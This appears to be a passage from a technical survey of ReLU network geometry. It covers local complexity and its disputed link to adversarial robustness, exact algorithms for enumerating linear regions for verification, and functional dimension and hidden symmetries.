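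Wider and deeper networks reach the late fall sooner, and so do networks with more training data. When Humayun and colleagues gave the digits random labels, more data instead prolonged the rise and delayed the late fall. Random labels contain no rule that could carry over to new images, so the late fall can't by itself be a sign of generalization.

Humayun and colleagues found that strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, delayed the fall on MNIST, while Patel and Montúfar found that more weight decay made it happen earlier. The difference between their measures may explain part of this disagreement, since only the density measure depends directly on the scale of the weights.

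### Fewer regions without labels

Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) extended the comparison to self-supervised learning in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*. Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels, for example by making it represent two altered copies of an image in similar ways. They trained networks for 100 epochs and counted regions exactly on a plane through three images from different classes. On MNIST, an ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions and 88% accuracy, while SimCLR, a self-supervised method that also pushes the representations of different images apart, had 4,297 regions and 84% accuracy. A supervised method needed about 7,200 regions to match SimCLR's accuracy. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the gap in regions was wider. The classifier had 78,178 regions and 80% accuracy, and SimCLR had 8,080 regions and 76% accuracy.

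They did not test robustness, and one of their experiments shows that a low count can be a bad sign. They removed a component of SimSiam, a training method, that keeps the network from giving every image the same representation. Within about 150 steps, the network had only 5% of its initial regions. The spread of the representations, which is the usual measure for detecting this failure, began to shrink steadily only around step 400. A falling region count can therefore give early warning that training has failed.

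### Linking boundaries to features and slopes

Patel and Montúfar's theorems connect local complexity to two other properties of a network. The first is the dimension of its features. The matrix V⁽ᵏ⁾ from the first section describes how the pre-activations of layer k respond to small input changes. Its rank is the number of independent input directions that affect the layer. The local rank LRₖ is this rank averaged over the data and the noise.

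To bound LC, replace φ by its largest value, 1/(σ√(2π)), and each gᵢ by 1. What remains is the sum of the lengths of the gradients, which are the rows of V⁽ᵏ⁾. If layer k has nₖ neurons and no V⁽ᵏ⁾ stretches an input change by more than a factor G, the lengths in that layer add up to at most G√(nₖ · rank V⁽ᵏ⁾). Therefore

LC ≤ G / (σ√(2π)) × Σₖ √(nₖ LRₖ).

Patel and Montúfar replace √nₖ with d, the number of inputs, which is valid if no layer has more than d² neurons. A network that reduces its inputs to a few features therefore has a low upper bound on its local complexity, provided that G stays moderate. They also prove a bound in the other direction, with correction terms. In six runs of a small regression task, local complexity and local rank fell together late in training, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.99 depending on the layer. On MNIST, local rank changed in a more complicated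 way.

The second property is what they call total variation, TV, the average length of the output's gradient over the data and the noise. Let Cₖ be the largest factor by which the layers after layer k can stretch a change in that layer's output. By the chain rule, the output's gradient is at most Cₖ times the sum of the gradients in layer k. Combining this with the formula for LC gives, for any η > 0,

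TV × L · φ(η) / max Cₖ ≤ LC + corrections,

where L is the number of layers. The corrections account for pre-activations farther than η from zero and for neurons with no active path to the output.

These corrections are essential because a function with no boundaries nearby is affine but not necessarily flat. The function y = 100x has no boundaries, yet changing its input by 0.01 changes its output by 1. If most pre-activations are many σ away from zero, LC is close to zero and the theorem gives almost no information about the slope. A function with low LC can also be steep if the later layers amplify strongly.

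Patel and Montúfar guarantee robustness itself only for networks with one input. Suppose the sign of the output gives the class, the output at a point is greater than γ, and the data density is at least c everywhere within ε of that point. If TV ≤ cγ, no change of size up to ε can flip the class. A flip would require the output to drop by more than γ over that interval, which alone would push TV above cγ. The argument fails with more inputs because TV is an average, and a steep, very narrow dip can flip the class while adding almost nothing to it.

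In Patel and Montúfar's own experiments, the argument linking boundaries to slopes and slopes to robustness does not always hold. On MNIST, with initial weights twice the usual size, LC and TV both fell late in training and adversarial accuracy rose. With initial weights of the usual size, LC still fell and adversarial accuracy still rose, but TV did not fall and even spiked. Patel and Montúfar attribute this to growth in the factors Cₖ. The bound still holds, but a smaller average slope can't explain the robustness in that case.

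### How much of the robustness is real

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it can fail on a network that isn't robust if the gradient is useless. In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) reproduced the late rise in adversarial accuracy and traced it to two side effects of very long training.

One side effect comes from rounding. Many classifiers train with the cross-entropy loss, which keeps pushing the correct class's score further above the others. Eventually the computer rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1. The gradient then becomes distorted or vanishes, so PGD has no useful direction to follow. The other side effect comes from Adam, a common training algorithm that takes larger steps when recent gradients have been small. After a long period of tiny gradients, its steps become too large and training becomes unstable.

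Van den Beemt and colleagues fixed each problem separately in MNIST networks like the one in the basic experiment. For the cross-entropy loss, they switched from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic. For the squared-error loss, which has no such rounding problem, they replaced Adam with AMSGrad, a variant that limits how much the steps can grow. In both cases, the late rise in adversarial accuracy and the late fall in local complexity disappeared. With AMSGrad, local complexity rose smoothly and levelled off.

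They also used stronger attacks on the networks that had seemed robust. One, ScaledPGD, shrinks the differences between class scores before computing the gradient, which avoids the rounding problem. The stronger attacks reduced ResNet18's adversarial accuracy to almost zero at ε = 0.06. Humayun and colleagues had reported the late fall in local complexity for almost the same network, so boundaries can move away from the data without making the network robust to changes of this size.

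Some robustness survived on MNIST, in the networks whose training had been unstable. Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest that even stronger attacks might remove it, or that the instability makes the network effectively smaller and somewhat more robust. Many neurons in these networks died, meaning they became inactive on every training image. A dead neuron is unlikely to have a boundary near the data, so dead neurons may explain part of the low local complexity. They can't explain why local complexity began to fall, because the fall started before they accumulated.

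### Cause or companion

The repairs removed both the fall in local complexity and the apparent robustness. The fall may have caused the robustness, or unstable training may have caused both. Humayun and colleagues found that batch normalization, which recentres and rescales each neuron's pre-activations during training, kept boundaries close to the data and prevented delayed robustness against PGD. But batch normalization also keeps the class scores from growing so large that rounding disables the attack, so either effect could explain why the robustness didn't appear.

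Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, intervened on trained networks instead. Massive activations are a few values inside a network that are far larger than the rest. If one coordinate of a layer's input is huge and a neuron gives it enough weight, that coordinate dominates the neuron's pre-activation, so the neuron's boundary is far from the input. They prove that a large enough coordinate keeps every boundary outside a ball around the input. The theorem requires that the coordinate dominate in every layer and that every neuron give it enough weight, and it covers only fully connected ReLU networks with skip connections.

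They then set the largest activations to zero in three transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen activations. In the table, consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they were correct.

| Network | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
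| ViT Tiny (images) | none | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| GPT (Shakespeare text) | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M (general text) | none | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

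This is good evidence that massive activations keep boundaries away from the data, but weaker evidence that the distance makes predictions robust, because zeroing the largest activations also damages the network in general. The GPT model lost more than half its accuracy before any attack, and a damaged network may change its predictions more easily for other reasons.

Fahradyan and colleagues also found that adversarial accuracy rose as local complexity fell, using AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that is stronger than PGD. This is consistent with van den Beemt and colleagues' ResNet18 result because the changes allowed were much smaller, with a limit of ε = 0.0025 for ResNet18 compared with 0.06 in van den Beemt and colleagues' test. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.0025 is less than one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Late training may well protect a network against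 changes this small and still leave it vulnerable to larger ones.

None of these experiments is a direct test, which would move the boundaries while holding accuracy, slopes and the lead of the correct class fixed. *GrokAlign* (2025) comes closer to shaping the geometry on purpose. It trains a network so that the rows of its local affine map line up with the training inputs, which flattens the regions around inputs of the same class, much as region migration does. Adversarial training, the standard way to make a network robust by training it on attacked inputs, did not produce this alignment, which suggests a network can become more robust without such alignment.

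## Computing the regions of a given network

Algorithms compute a network's regions from its weights and biases. Some move from each region to its neighbours, and others divide the input space one layer at a time. Both kinds are exact apart from rounding, and current programs can list millions of regions for networks with a few inputs. Listing every region of an image classifier is infeasible, so programs compute only the regions in a slice of the input space or in a neighbourhood of a chosen input.

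### Marching from region to region

Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, give a marching algorithm for networks that control vehicles and other machines:

1. Choose an input that doesn't lie on a boundary, run the network on it and put its activation pattern on a waiting list.
2. Take a pattern from the list. Compute its local affine map and the inequalities of its region, one per hidden neuron, with the formulas from the first section.
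3. Find out which inequalities form faces of the region.
4. For each face, switch the state of the neuron it belongs to. This gives the pattern on the other side. Add it to the list unless it has come up before.
5. Return to step 2 until the list is empty.

Step 3 uses linear programming to find which of the inequalities aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ form faces. The test for inequality i maximizes aᵢ·x subject to all the other inequalities. If the maximum is greater than bᵢ, inequality i excludes points that the others allow, so it forms a face. Otherwise it is redundant.

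The three-neuron example from the first section shows the whole process. Its neurons are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2). Starting at (3, 1), where all three are active, the search visits the regions in this order:

| Pattern | Inequalities from h1, h2, h3 | Redundant | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0, x1 ≥ 1 | none | 011, 101, 110 |
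| 011 | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 2 | h2 | 111, 010 |
| 101 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 ≥ 2 | h1 | 111, 100 |
| 110 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0, x1 ≤ 1 | none | 010, 100, 111 |
| 010 | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 2 | none | 110, 000, 011 |
| 100 | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | none | 000, 110, 101 |
| 000 | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0, −2 ≤ 0 | h3 | 100, 010 |

The waiting list is empty after the seventh region. The neighbour column has 18 entries, two for each of the nine faces. When the search crosses from 111 to 101, only h2 changes state, but the inequality for h3 also changes, from x1 ≥ 1 to x1 + x2 ≥ 2, because the boundary of h3 bends there. The search never generates the eighth pattern, 001. No input produces this pattern, because the pre-activation of h3 is −2 when h1 and h2 are both inactive.

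The search finds every region because a path of shared faces connects any two of them. A straight line joins the starting point to a point inside any other region. If the line passes through a place where several faces meet, shifting its end point slightly avoids this. The line then crosses finitely many faces, one at a time, and the algorithm lists the region behind each. The same argument works inside a box or any other convex set of inputs, because the line stays inside the set.

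Computing each region takes up to one linear program per hidden neuron, so a network with 300 neurons and 40,000 regions can require 12 million linear programs. Most of them only confirm that an inequality is redundant, since regions have on average at most 2d neighbours. Vincent and Schwager save time by first drawing a box around the region. Any inequality that holds on the entire box is redundant, and this quick check can identify up to 90% of the redundant inequalities. Their program can also move finished regions to external storage and keep only the patterns in memory.

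Gaines and Bi ran their experiments with a similar search, which Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) call Relucent in *Hyperlyve*. The search also records a link whenever a face leads to a region already on the list, so it returns the complete connectivity graph.

### Cutting edges instead of regions

The layer-by-layer strategy starts with a bounded set of inputs, such as a box, and cuts it along the boundary of one neuron after another. Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, points out that a program repeats work if it cuts each region separately. In d dimensions, an edge typically belongs to 2^(d−1) regions, so when a cut crosses the edge, the program computes the same new corner once for each region.

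Berzins's algorithm stores only corners and edges. For each neuron, it computes the pre-activation at every corner and finds the edges where the pre-activation has opposite signs at the two ends. The pre-activation is affine along an edge, so linear interpolation gives the exact point where it is zero. The algorithm makes that point a new corner, then adds an edge between new corners that lie on the same two-dimensional face.

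In the example network on the square with corners (±3, ±3), the first two neurons produce an edge from (0, 0) to (3, 3). The pre-activation of h3 is −2 at (0, 0) and 4 at (3, 3), so it is zero a third of the way along, at (1, 1). The same calculation on the edge from (0, 0) to (3, −3) gives (1, −1). Both points lie on the right wedge, so an edge joins them. This edge is the vertical segment of the boundary of h3, and the boundary bends at each end of it.

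These steps are simple operations on large arrays, which suit a graphics processor (GPU), and the program handles millions of corners and edges in seconds. Knowing the corners makes it easy to find the maximum of an affine function on a bounded region, because the function is largest at a corner. But a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners and only 2d faces, so inequalities describe a region more compactly when there are many inputs. The regions can be rebuilt from the edges, but this takes considerable extra memory and time. Berzins considers the method impractical for more than eight inputs, even for small networks.

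### Exact slices of large networks

Restricting a network to a plane turns it into a ReLU network with two inputs, the coordinates on the plane, so the number of pixels in the original input hardly matters. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) uses this to compute exact slices of networks far too large for a complete enumeration of their regions.

SplineCam starts with a polygon on the plane and cuts it along the lines of the first layer's neurons. Inside each resulting piece, the second layer's boundaries are straight lines too. SplineCam computes where these lines cross each other and the edges of the piece, treats the crossings as the nodes of a graph, and finds the graph's smallest closed loops, each of which outlines a new region. It repeats this for every piece and every layer.

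For a one-layer network with 8,002 inputs and 1,000 neurons, SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it found about 1,000 regions in about seven minutes. On one slice through MNIST, a fully connected network had 318 regions and a convolutional network with slightly fewer parameters had 8,814. The regions in both networks had four corners on average, which agrees with the limit of 2d neighbours for d = 2.

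The VGG16 slice is exact for a slightly altered network. Humayun and colleagues replaced a max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, with one that averages them. The 2024 survey *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* leaves the efficient computation of slices with more than two dimensions to future research.

### Hyperlyve's tree of regions

Marching is hard to divide among many processors if they all share one list of visited patterns. Hyperlyve, which Yarbrough and colleagues presented in November 2026, avoids a shared list by combining marching with the layer-by-layer strategy. An earlier paper, *Hyperlyve* (2026), covered only networks with one hidden layer.

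The program first marches through the regions that the first layer creates within a chosen set of inputs. It then searches inside each region separately, using only the second layer's neurons and never crossing that region's faces. It searches the resulting regions in the same way with the third layer's neurons, and so on. In the example network, the first layer creates the four wedges, and the search ends with seven regions. Four processors could search the wedges without exchanging information, since no region lies in more than one wedge.

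After crossing a face, Hyperlyve solves one small linear program to find the largest ball that fits into the new region. If the ball's radius is practically zero, the region is not real and Hyperlyve drops it. Otherwise QuickHull, a standard geometric algorithm, computes all the region's faces and corners together, instead of testing every neuron separately. The computation QuickHull needs rises steeply with the number of inputs, and Yarbrough and colleagues expect linear programs to become the better choice again in higher dimensions.

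The table gives average times in seconds for Hyperlyve, RPM and Relucent on a 64-core processor, with a limit of one hour per run. "6 × 50" means six hidden layers of 50 neurons each.

| Network | Hidden layers | Inputs | Regions | Hyperlyve | RPM | Relucent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 5 × 128 | 1 | 236 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 105.2 |
| SIS6 Lyapunov | 3 × 8 | 6 | 284 | 4.6 | wrong result | 3.0 |
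| LunarLander RL | 2 × 64 | 8 | 734 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 36.5 |
| Lorenz Lyapunov | 2 × 24 | 3 | 8,222 | 4.8 | wrong result | 19.8 |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 × 16 | 3 | 31,168 | 5.2 | 97.2 | 71.5 |
| ACAS Xu | 6 × 50 | 5 | 39,835 | 8.0 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 |
| TaxiNet | 4 × 256, 2 × 16, 1 × 8 | 2 | 280,217 | 77.6 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| Rejoin RL | 2 × 256 | 8 | 6,370,164 | 940.2 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |

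ACAS Xu networks advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, TaxiNet is part of a system that keeps a taxiing plane on the centre line of a runway, and the two Lyapunov networks are used to prove that a system is stable. Yarbrough and colleagues summarize the results as a speedup of more than 150 times, which is Hyperlyve's speedup over Relucent on ACAS Xu. Hyperlyve is 44 times faster than RPM on that network, partly because it uses many processor cores at once. On each of the three networks with fewer than 1,000 regions, Hyperlyve takes 4.6 seconds and one of the rivals is faster, so Hyperlyve probably has a fixed startup time of a few seconds.

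The region counts depend on the set of inputs the programs searched, which the paper doesn't give for the networks in the table. This set must be small in some cases. If the 64 hyperplanes of LunarLander's first layer are in general position, they alone divide the full eight-dimensional input space into about 5.1 billion regions, but the table lists only 734. The ACAS Xu row therefore shows how fast the programs are, but not which flight situations the 39,835 regions cover.

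For a version of TaxiNet that includes the plane's motion, Vincent and Schwager searched all positions within 5 metres of the centre line and all headings within 15 degrees of it. RPM found 93,298 regions in 44 hours on an older computer.

### Too many inputs

Hyperlyve listed about 6,800 regions per second for Rejoin RL. At that speed, listing the 5.1 billion regions of LunarLander's first layer would take almost nine days. A single layer of 100 neurons on an image of 784 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ regions, and listing them would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ years. Mixed-integer programming instead treats the state of each neuron as a yes-or-no variable in an optimization problem, but there are just as many regions to count. Berzins notes that Serra and colleagues needed tens of hours to count the roughly 10 million regions of an MNIST network with only 22 hidden neurons.

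A fast method for counting the linear regions of any network probably doesn't exist. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting them is #P-complete for networks with one hidden layer, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The simple formula for one layer doesn't contradict this, because it applies only when the hyperplanes are in general position.

Feeding a network's output back into it repeatedly also increases the number of regions. Vincent and Schwager trained a small network with two inputs to predict how an oscillator moves in a tenth of a second. That network has 248 regions, and ten copies in a row, which predict a full second, have 33,946.

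### Boundaries that coincide and numbers that round

A search that switches one neuron at a time can fail if several neurons change state at the same place. On the line x2 = 0 in the example, the pre-activations of h1 and h2 both equal x1. At x1 = 0.5, the pattern is 110 and both neurons contribute the inequality x1 ≥ 0. If the program tests each inequality against the other, it finds both redundant and the search never crosses x1 = 0. If it removes the duplicate and then switches only h1, it gets the pattern 010, whose inequalities x1 ≤ 0 and x1 ≥ 0 hold together only at the point x1 = 0. To reach the next region, 000, it has to switch both neurons together.

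Vincent and Schwager therefore remove duplicate inequalities before the test. They prove that a neuron keeps its state when the program crosses a shared face into the neighboring region, unless the neuron's inequality coincides with that face or has the trivial form 0 ≤ 0. The program must set the state again for every neuron in either of these cases. Hyperlyve also switches all neurons whose boundaries coincide with the face.

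For almost all parameters such coincidences don't occur, but some networks are deliberately designed to have degenerate arrangements. A Lyapunov network has to be zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, so the origin must be a corner of its regions. Yarbrough and colleagues ensure this by setting all biases in the first layer to zero, so that every hyperplane of that layer passes through the origin. They report that RPM returns wrong results for such networks. Rounding is a plausible cause, because many boundaries touch a region only at the origin. For these boundaries the maximum in the linear program is exactly bᵢ, and even a tiny error can turn a redundant inequality into a false face.

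Every program needs a tolerance for such borderline cases. Gaines and Bi slightly relax the inequality they test, and SplineCam calculates mostly in double precision, which takes more memory. Hyperlyve's threshold for the largest ball removes false regions, but it can also remove real ones that are extremely thin, and the proof that Hyperlyve finds every region doesn't account for this threshold. The output can't change much across a thin region unless its slope there is steep, but a formal proof has to cover steep slopes too.

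Small errors occur in practice. One layer of 16 neurons on five inputs has exactly 6,885 regions if the hyperplanes are in general position. Gaines and Bi report an average of 6,884.87 for such networks, so their search apparently missed a region in some runs. Berzins evaluated the neurons that should be zero at each computed corner and found errors about ten million times smaller than the width of the box. This check confirms the corners that were found but can't detect missing ones.

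### What a slice or an unfinished search establishes

An incomplete list of regions can disprove a safety property, because a single bad input is enough. Vincent and Schwager tested whether four ACAS Xu networks ever report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Two of them do, and RPM detected this in 0.01 seconds each because it could stop at the first unsafe region. An exact layer-by-layer method needed 5 to 7 seconds. For the two safe networks, RPM had to finish the search, which took 20 and 32 seconds, and the other method was almost twice as fast.

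A proof that a property holds for a set of inputs must cover every region that overlaps the set. In the example network, the line x2 = 3 passes through the regions 000, 100, 101 and 111, and an exact slice would confirm that h3 is active at every point on the line where x1 is positive. This does not hold for all inputs with positive x1, because h3 is inactive at (0.5, 0), which lies in the triangular region 110 that the line misses.

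Two-dimensional slices of image classifiers have the same limitation. The plane through three training images consists of weighted mixtures of them, and almost no other real photograph lies on it. Humayun and colleagues found that the statistics of randomly oriented slices around the same image vary little, so a few slices may describe the typical density of regions there quite well, but they could miss an unusual region in a direction that none of them covers.

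A march can also stop early on purpose. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proposes exploring outward from a given input to find the regions that a system reaches in practice and ignore those far outside its operating range. It measures the distance between two regions by the number of neurons whose states differ. Gaines and Bi warn that this number can be too low, because a path may have to cross the same bent boundary more than once. For a neuron with pre-activation |x1| − 1, going from x1 = −2 to x1 = 2 crosses its boundary twice and leaves its state unchanged. The number of crossings also doesn't determine how far apart the inputs are, so a search that covers all regions within ten crossings may still miss part of the operating range. A search covers the whole range if it is confined to it and runs until the waiting list is empty.

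Sometimes a theorem guarantees that searching only some of the regions is enough. For the oscillator, Vincent and Schwager wanted all starting states that lead into a given set after ten steps. They first checked the affine maps of the one-step network and found that it is continuously invertible, so these states form one connected piece. The search therefore did not need to continue past any region that contained none of them. It explored 2,735 of the 33,946 regions and took one minute instead of 16.

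## Functional dimension: how many ways the function can change

The regions describe the function a network computes at one setting of its parameters, but training, rounding and deliberate edits change those parameters. Rescaling a neuron, for example by doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights, does not change the function. Functional dimension is the number of independent small parameter changes that do change it, and is therefore always lower than the number of parameters in a network with hidden layers. It also differs from one parameter setting to another.

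### The realization map and its fibers

An architecture fixes the number of inputs, neurons in each hidden layer and outputs. The example network from the first section has two inputs, one hidden layer of two neurons and one output, so its architecture is (2, 2, 1). If an architecture has D parameters, each parameter setting θ is a point in D-dimensional space. The realization map sends θ to the function that the network computes with those parameters. The fiber of a function is the set of all parameter settings that the map sends to it.

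Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer leaves the function unchanged, but it jumps to a separate point in the fiber, so it adds no directions. Rescaling a hidden neuron also leaves the function unchanged, and because it is continuous, it adds one direction to the fiber for each hidden neuron. The number of directions that change the function is therefore at most D minus the number of hidden neurons. Grigsby and colleagues, who introduced functional dimension, proved this upper bound and showed with a small example that the true number can be much lower.

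Their example has architecture (1, 2, 1), with a ReLU on the output as well:

y = ReLU(v₁ ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + v₂ ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + c).

A ReLU network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output has seven parameters. When the second hidden neuron's bias b₂ is −1 and the other parameters are all 1, the output is 1 up to x = −1, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and rises with slope 2 after that. Five numbers describe this function: two bend points, two slopes and the height of the flat part. Small parameter changes can alter each of them independently, so the functional dimension is 5. The other two directions in parameter space rescale the two hidden neurons without changing the function.

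Now set w₂ = v₂ = 1 and the other parameters to −1. The first hidden neuron is active only for x < −1, where it makes the output's pre-activation more negative. The output is 0 up to x = 2 and has slope 1 after that. One bend point and one slope describe the function, so the functional dimension is 2, and a five-dimensional fiber passes through this parameter setting. Small changes to w₁, b₁ or v₁ do not change any output.

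### The rank of a Jacobian

Few networks are simple enough to count this way. The general method starts with a finite set X of inputs, called a batch. For each output at each input, compute how fast it responds to a small change in each parameter. These rates form the Jacobian matrix J, with one row for each output at each input and one column for each parameter. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the outputs on X. This is the batch functional dimension. The functional dimension at θ is the largest value that any batch can give:

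functional dimension at θ = max over X of rank J(X, θ).

The functional dimension of an architecture is the maximum of this number over all θ as well. The definition leaves out inputs where the derivatives don't exist, all of which lie on region boundaries.

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in training, builds the matrix one row at a time. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, report that, for large networks, computing the rank takes longer than building the matrix.

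They also prove that the regions largely determine the rank. For almost all parameters, the batch functional dimension depends only on the activation patterns of the inputs in the batch. If the patterns stay fixed, each output before any final transformation is a polynomial in the parameters, a sum of products of weights and biases along paths of active neurons. The rank falls below its usual value only where certain determinants, which are also polynomials, are zero, and a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of volume zero. Similarly, for almost all parameters, the functional dimension at θ depends only on which activation patterns occur somewhere in the input space. If one network has all the patterns of another with the same architecture, its functional dimension is at least as high.

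### Seven directions, three of them visible

The two-neuron example has nine parameters: four weights and two biases in the hidden layer, and two weights and one bias in the output layer. The table gives the Jacobian's row for an input (x1, x2) in each wedge.

| Pattern | Weights and bias of h1 | Weights and bias of h2 | Output weight of h1 | Output weight of h2 | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
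| 11 | x1, x2, 1 | x1, x2, 1 | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | 1 |
| 10 | x1, x2, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | x1 + x2 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 0 | x1, x2, 1 | 0 | x1 − x2 | 1 |
| 00 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the entry for h1's output weight is the sum of the entries for h1's two incoming weights, and the entry for h2's output weight is the difference of the entries for h2's incoming weights. These two dependencies correspond to the two rescalings. The other seven columns are independent if, for example, the batch has three inputs from the right wedge, three from the top wedge and one from the left wedge, and no three from the same wedge lie on a line. The functional dimension is therefore 9 − 2 = 7, the most this architecture allows.

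Suppose instead that every input in the batch comes from the right wedge, where both neurons are active. Every entry of every row is then a combination of x1, x2 and 1, so the rank is at most 3. Three non-collinear inputs are enough to reach this bound. The function on the wedge is affine in x1 and x2, so three numbers describe it completely.

Four of the seven directions of functional change therefore leave the outputs on this batch unchanged. Three of them shift part of a weight or bias from one hidden neuron to the other. The fourth shifts a constant from a hidden neuron's bias to the output bias. For example, the weights of h1 can change from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1) while those of h2 change from (1, −1) to (0.5, −1). At (3, 1), the pre-activations change from 4 and 2 to 5.5 and 0.5, and the output is still 6. At (1, 3), in the top wedge, the output rises from 4 to 4.5.

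### What this means for testing

How much the tests reveal about the function depends on which activation patterns they reach, so running more tests in the same few regions doesn't reveal more. One can check for gaps by adding inputs of a new kind and seeing whether the rank rises. If it does, the earlier tests didn't detect some small changes to the function. The size of the test set also limits the rank to at most mk, because m inputs to a network with k outputs give only mk rows.

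If a test set reaches the full functional dimension, any small parameter change that alters the function to first order also alters at least one test output. This guarantee is local, so a very different network may still pass the tests, and checking whether two networks agree everywhere takes other methods. A low rank is not always a problem. If the inputs in use never leave the right wedge, the four invisible directions can't affect any output that matters.

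Bona-Pellissier and colleagues' sampling theorem estimates how many random inputs are enough to reach the full value. Let p be the probability that a random input lands in the least likely region, and n* the size of the smallest batch that reaches the full value. With n ≥ 2n*/p independent inputs, the probability of not reaching it is at most 4/(np). In the example, n* = 7, and inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution land in each wedge with probability ¼, so 1,600 inputs reach the full value with probability at least 99%. The theorem gives no practical guarantee for large networks, because p can't exceed one divided by the number of regions, which is enormous for image classifiers.

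### How hidden symmetries arise

A hidden symmetry is a way to change the parameters without changing the function, other than by reordering or rescaling neurons. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes four mechanisms that produce hidden symmetries.

A neuron can be inactive on every input and stay inactive when its parameters change slightly. After the first layer, this happens whenever a neuron's weights and bias are all negative, because its inputs are outputs of ReLUs, which are never negative. Suppose the layers before and after the neuron have w neurons each. Then small changes to its w incoming weights, its bias and its w outgoing weights have no effect on the function, which makes 2w + 1 redundant directions. Rescaling already made one of them redundant, so the functional dimension falls by 2w.

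If two neurons in consecutive layers are never active at the same time, the weight between them has no effect. For example, let h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x) and h3 = ReLU(h2 − h1 − 1). Then h3 is active only for x < −1, where h1 is zero, so changing the weight between h1 and h3 from −1 to −2 doesn't change the function. Each such pair removes one direction in which the function can change.

A later ReLU can also erase what earlier layers computed. In the first section's example, h = ReLU(x) followed by y = ReLU(h − 1), the bend at x = 0 does not appear in the output. Raising the first bias from 0 to 0.5 and lowering the second from −1 to −1.5 moves the bend to x = −0.5, but y is still x − 1 for x > 1 and zero elsewhere.

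The last mechanism occurs when the outputs of a layer lie in a flat subspace wherever a neuron in the next layer is active. Take h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x − 1) and h3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 3). The neuron h3 is active only for x > 2, where h1 − h2 − 1 is always zero. Adding a small multiple of this expression to the pre-activation of h3 therefore doesn't change the neuron's output. With a multiple of 0.5, the neuron becomes ReLU(1.5h1 + 0.5h2 − 3.5). At x = 3, where h1 = 3 and h2 = 2, both versions output 2. The change rotates the neuron's hyperplane around its intersection with the subspace.

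### How common they are at random settings

To find out how often hidden symmetries occur, Grigsby and colleagues generated 5,000 random parameter settings for each of several architectures and estimated the functional dimension at each setting. The networks had one output and as many inputs as there were neurons in each hidden layer. The researchers drew the weights from the usual random initialization for ReLU networks and set the biases to small random numbers. The table shows how many settings reached the upper bound. Depth counts the output layer, so a network of depth 4 has three hidden layers.

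| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

They estimated the functional dimension by computing the rank on random inputs, using 100 times as many inputs as the highest possible rank. For depth 4 and width 5, the highest possible rank is 80, so they used 8,000 inputs. This estimate can be too low but not too high, because a finite batch may miss a region where some parameter has its only effect, and adding the missing rows can't lower the rank. Apart from rounding errors, a setting whose estimate reaches the highest possible rank therefore has full functional dimension. If the estimate falls short, the setting may have a hidden symmetry, or the sample may have been too small. Repeating the experiment with different numbers of inputs didn't change the conclusions.

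Grigsby and colleagues suggest that depth makes the activity of individual neurons more variable, so more of them are inactive on all inputs or erase earlier computations. With more inputs and wider layers, the boundaries of neurons in neighbouring layers are more likely to cross, so it is less likely that two neurons are never active together. In a second experiment with the number of inputs fixed at 5, wider hidden layers slightly reduced the share of settings with full dimension, so the benefit did not come from width alone.

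Neurons with only negative parameters account for a small part of the shortfall. At width 5, a neuron after the first hidden layer has six parameters of its own, and all six are negative with probability 1/64. A network of depth 4 has ten neurons after the first hidden layer, so about 15% of the networks contain at least one whose parameters are all negative. At width 10, only about 1% do, but 52% of the settings fell short.

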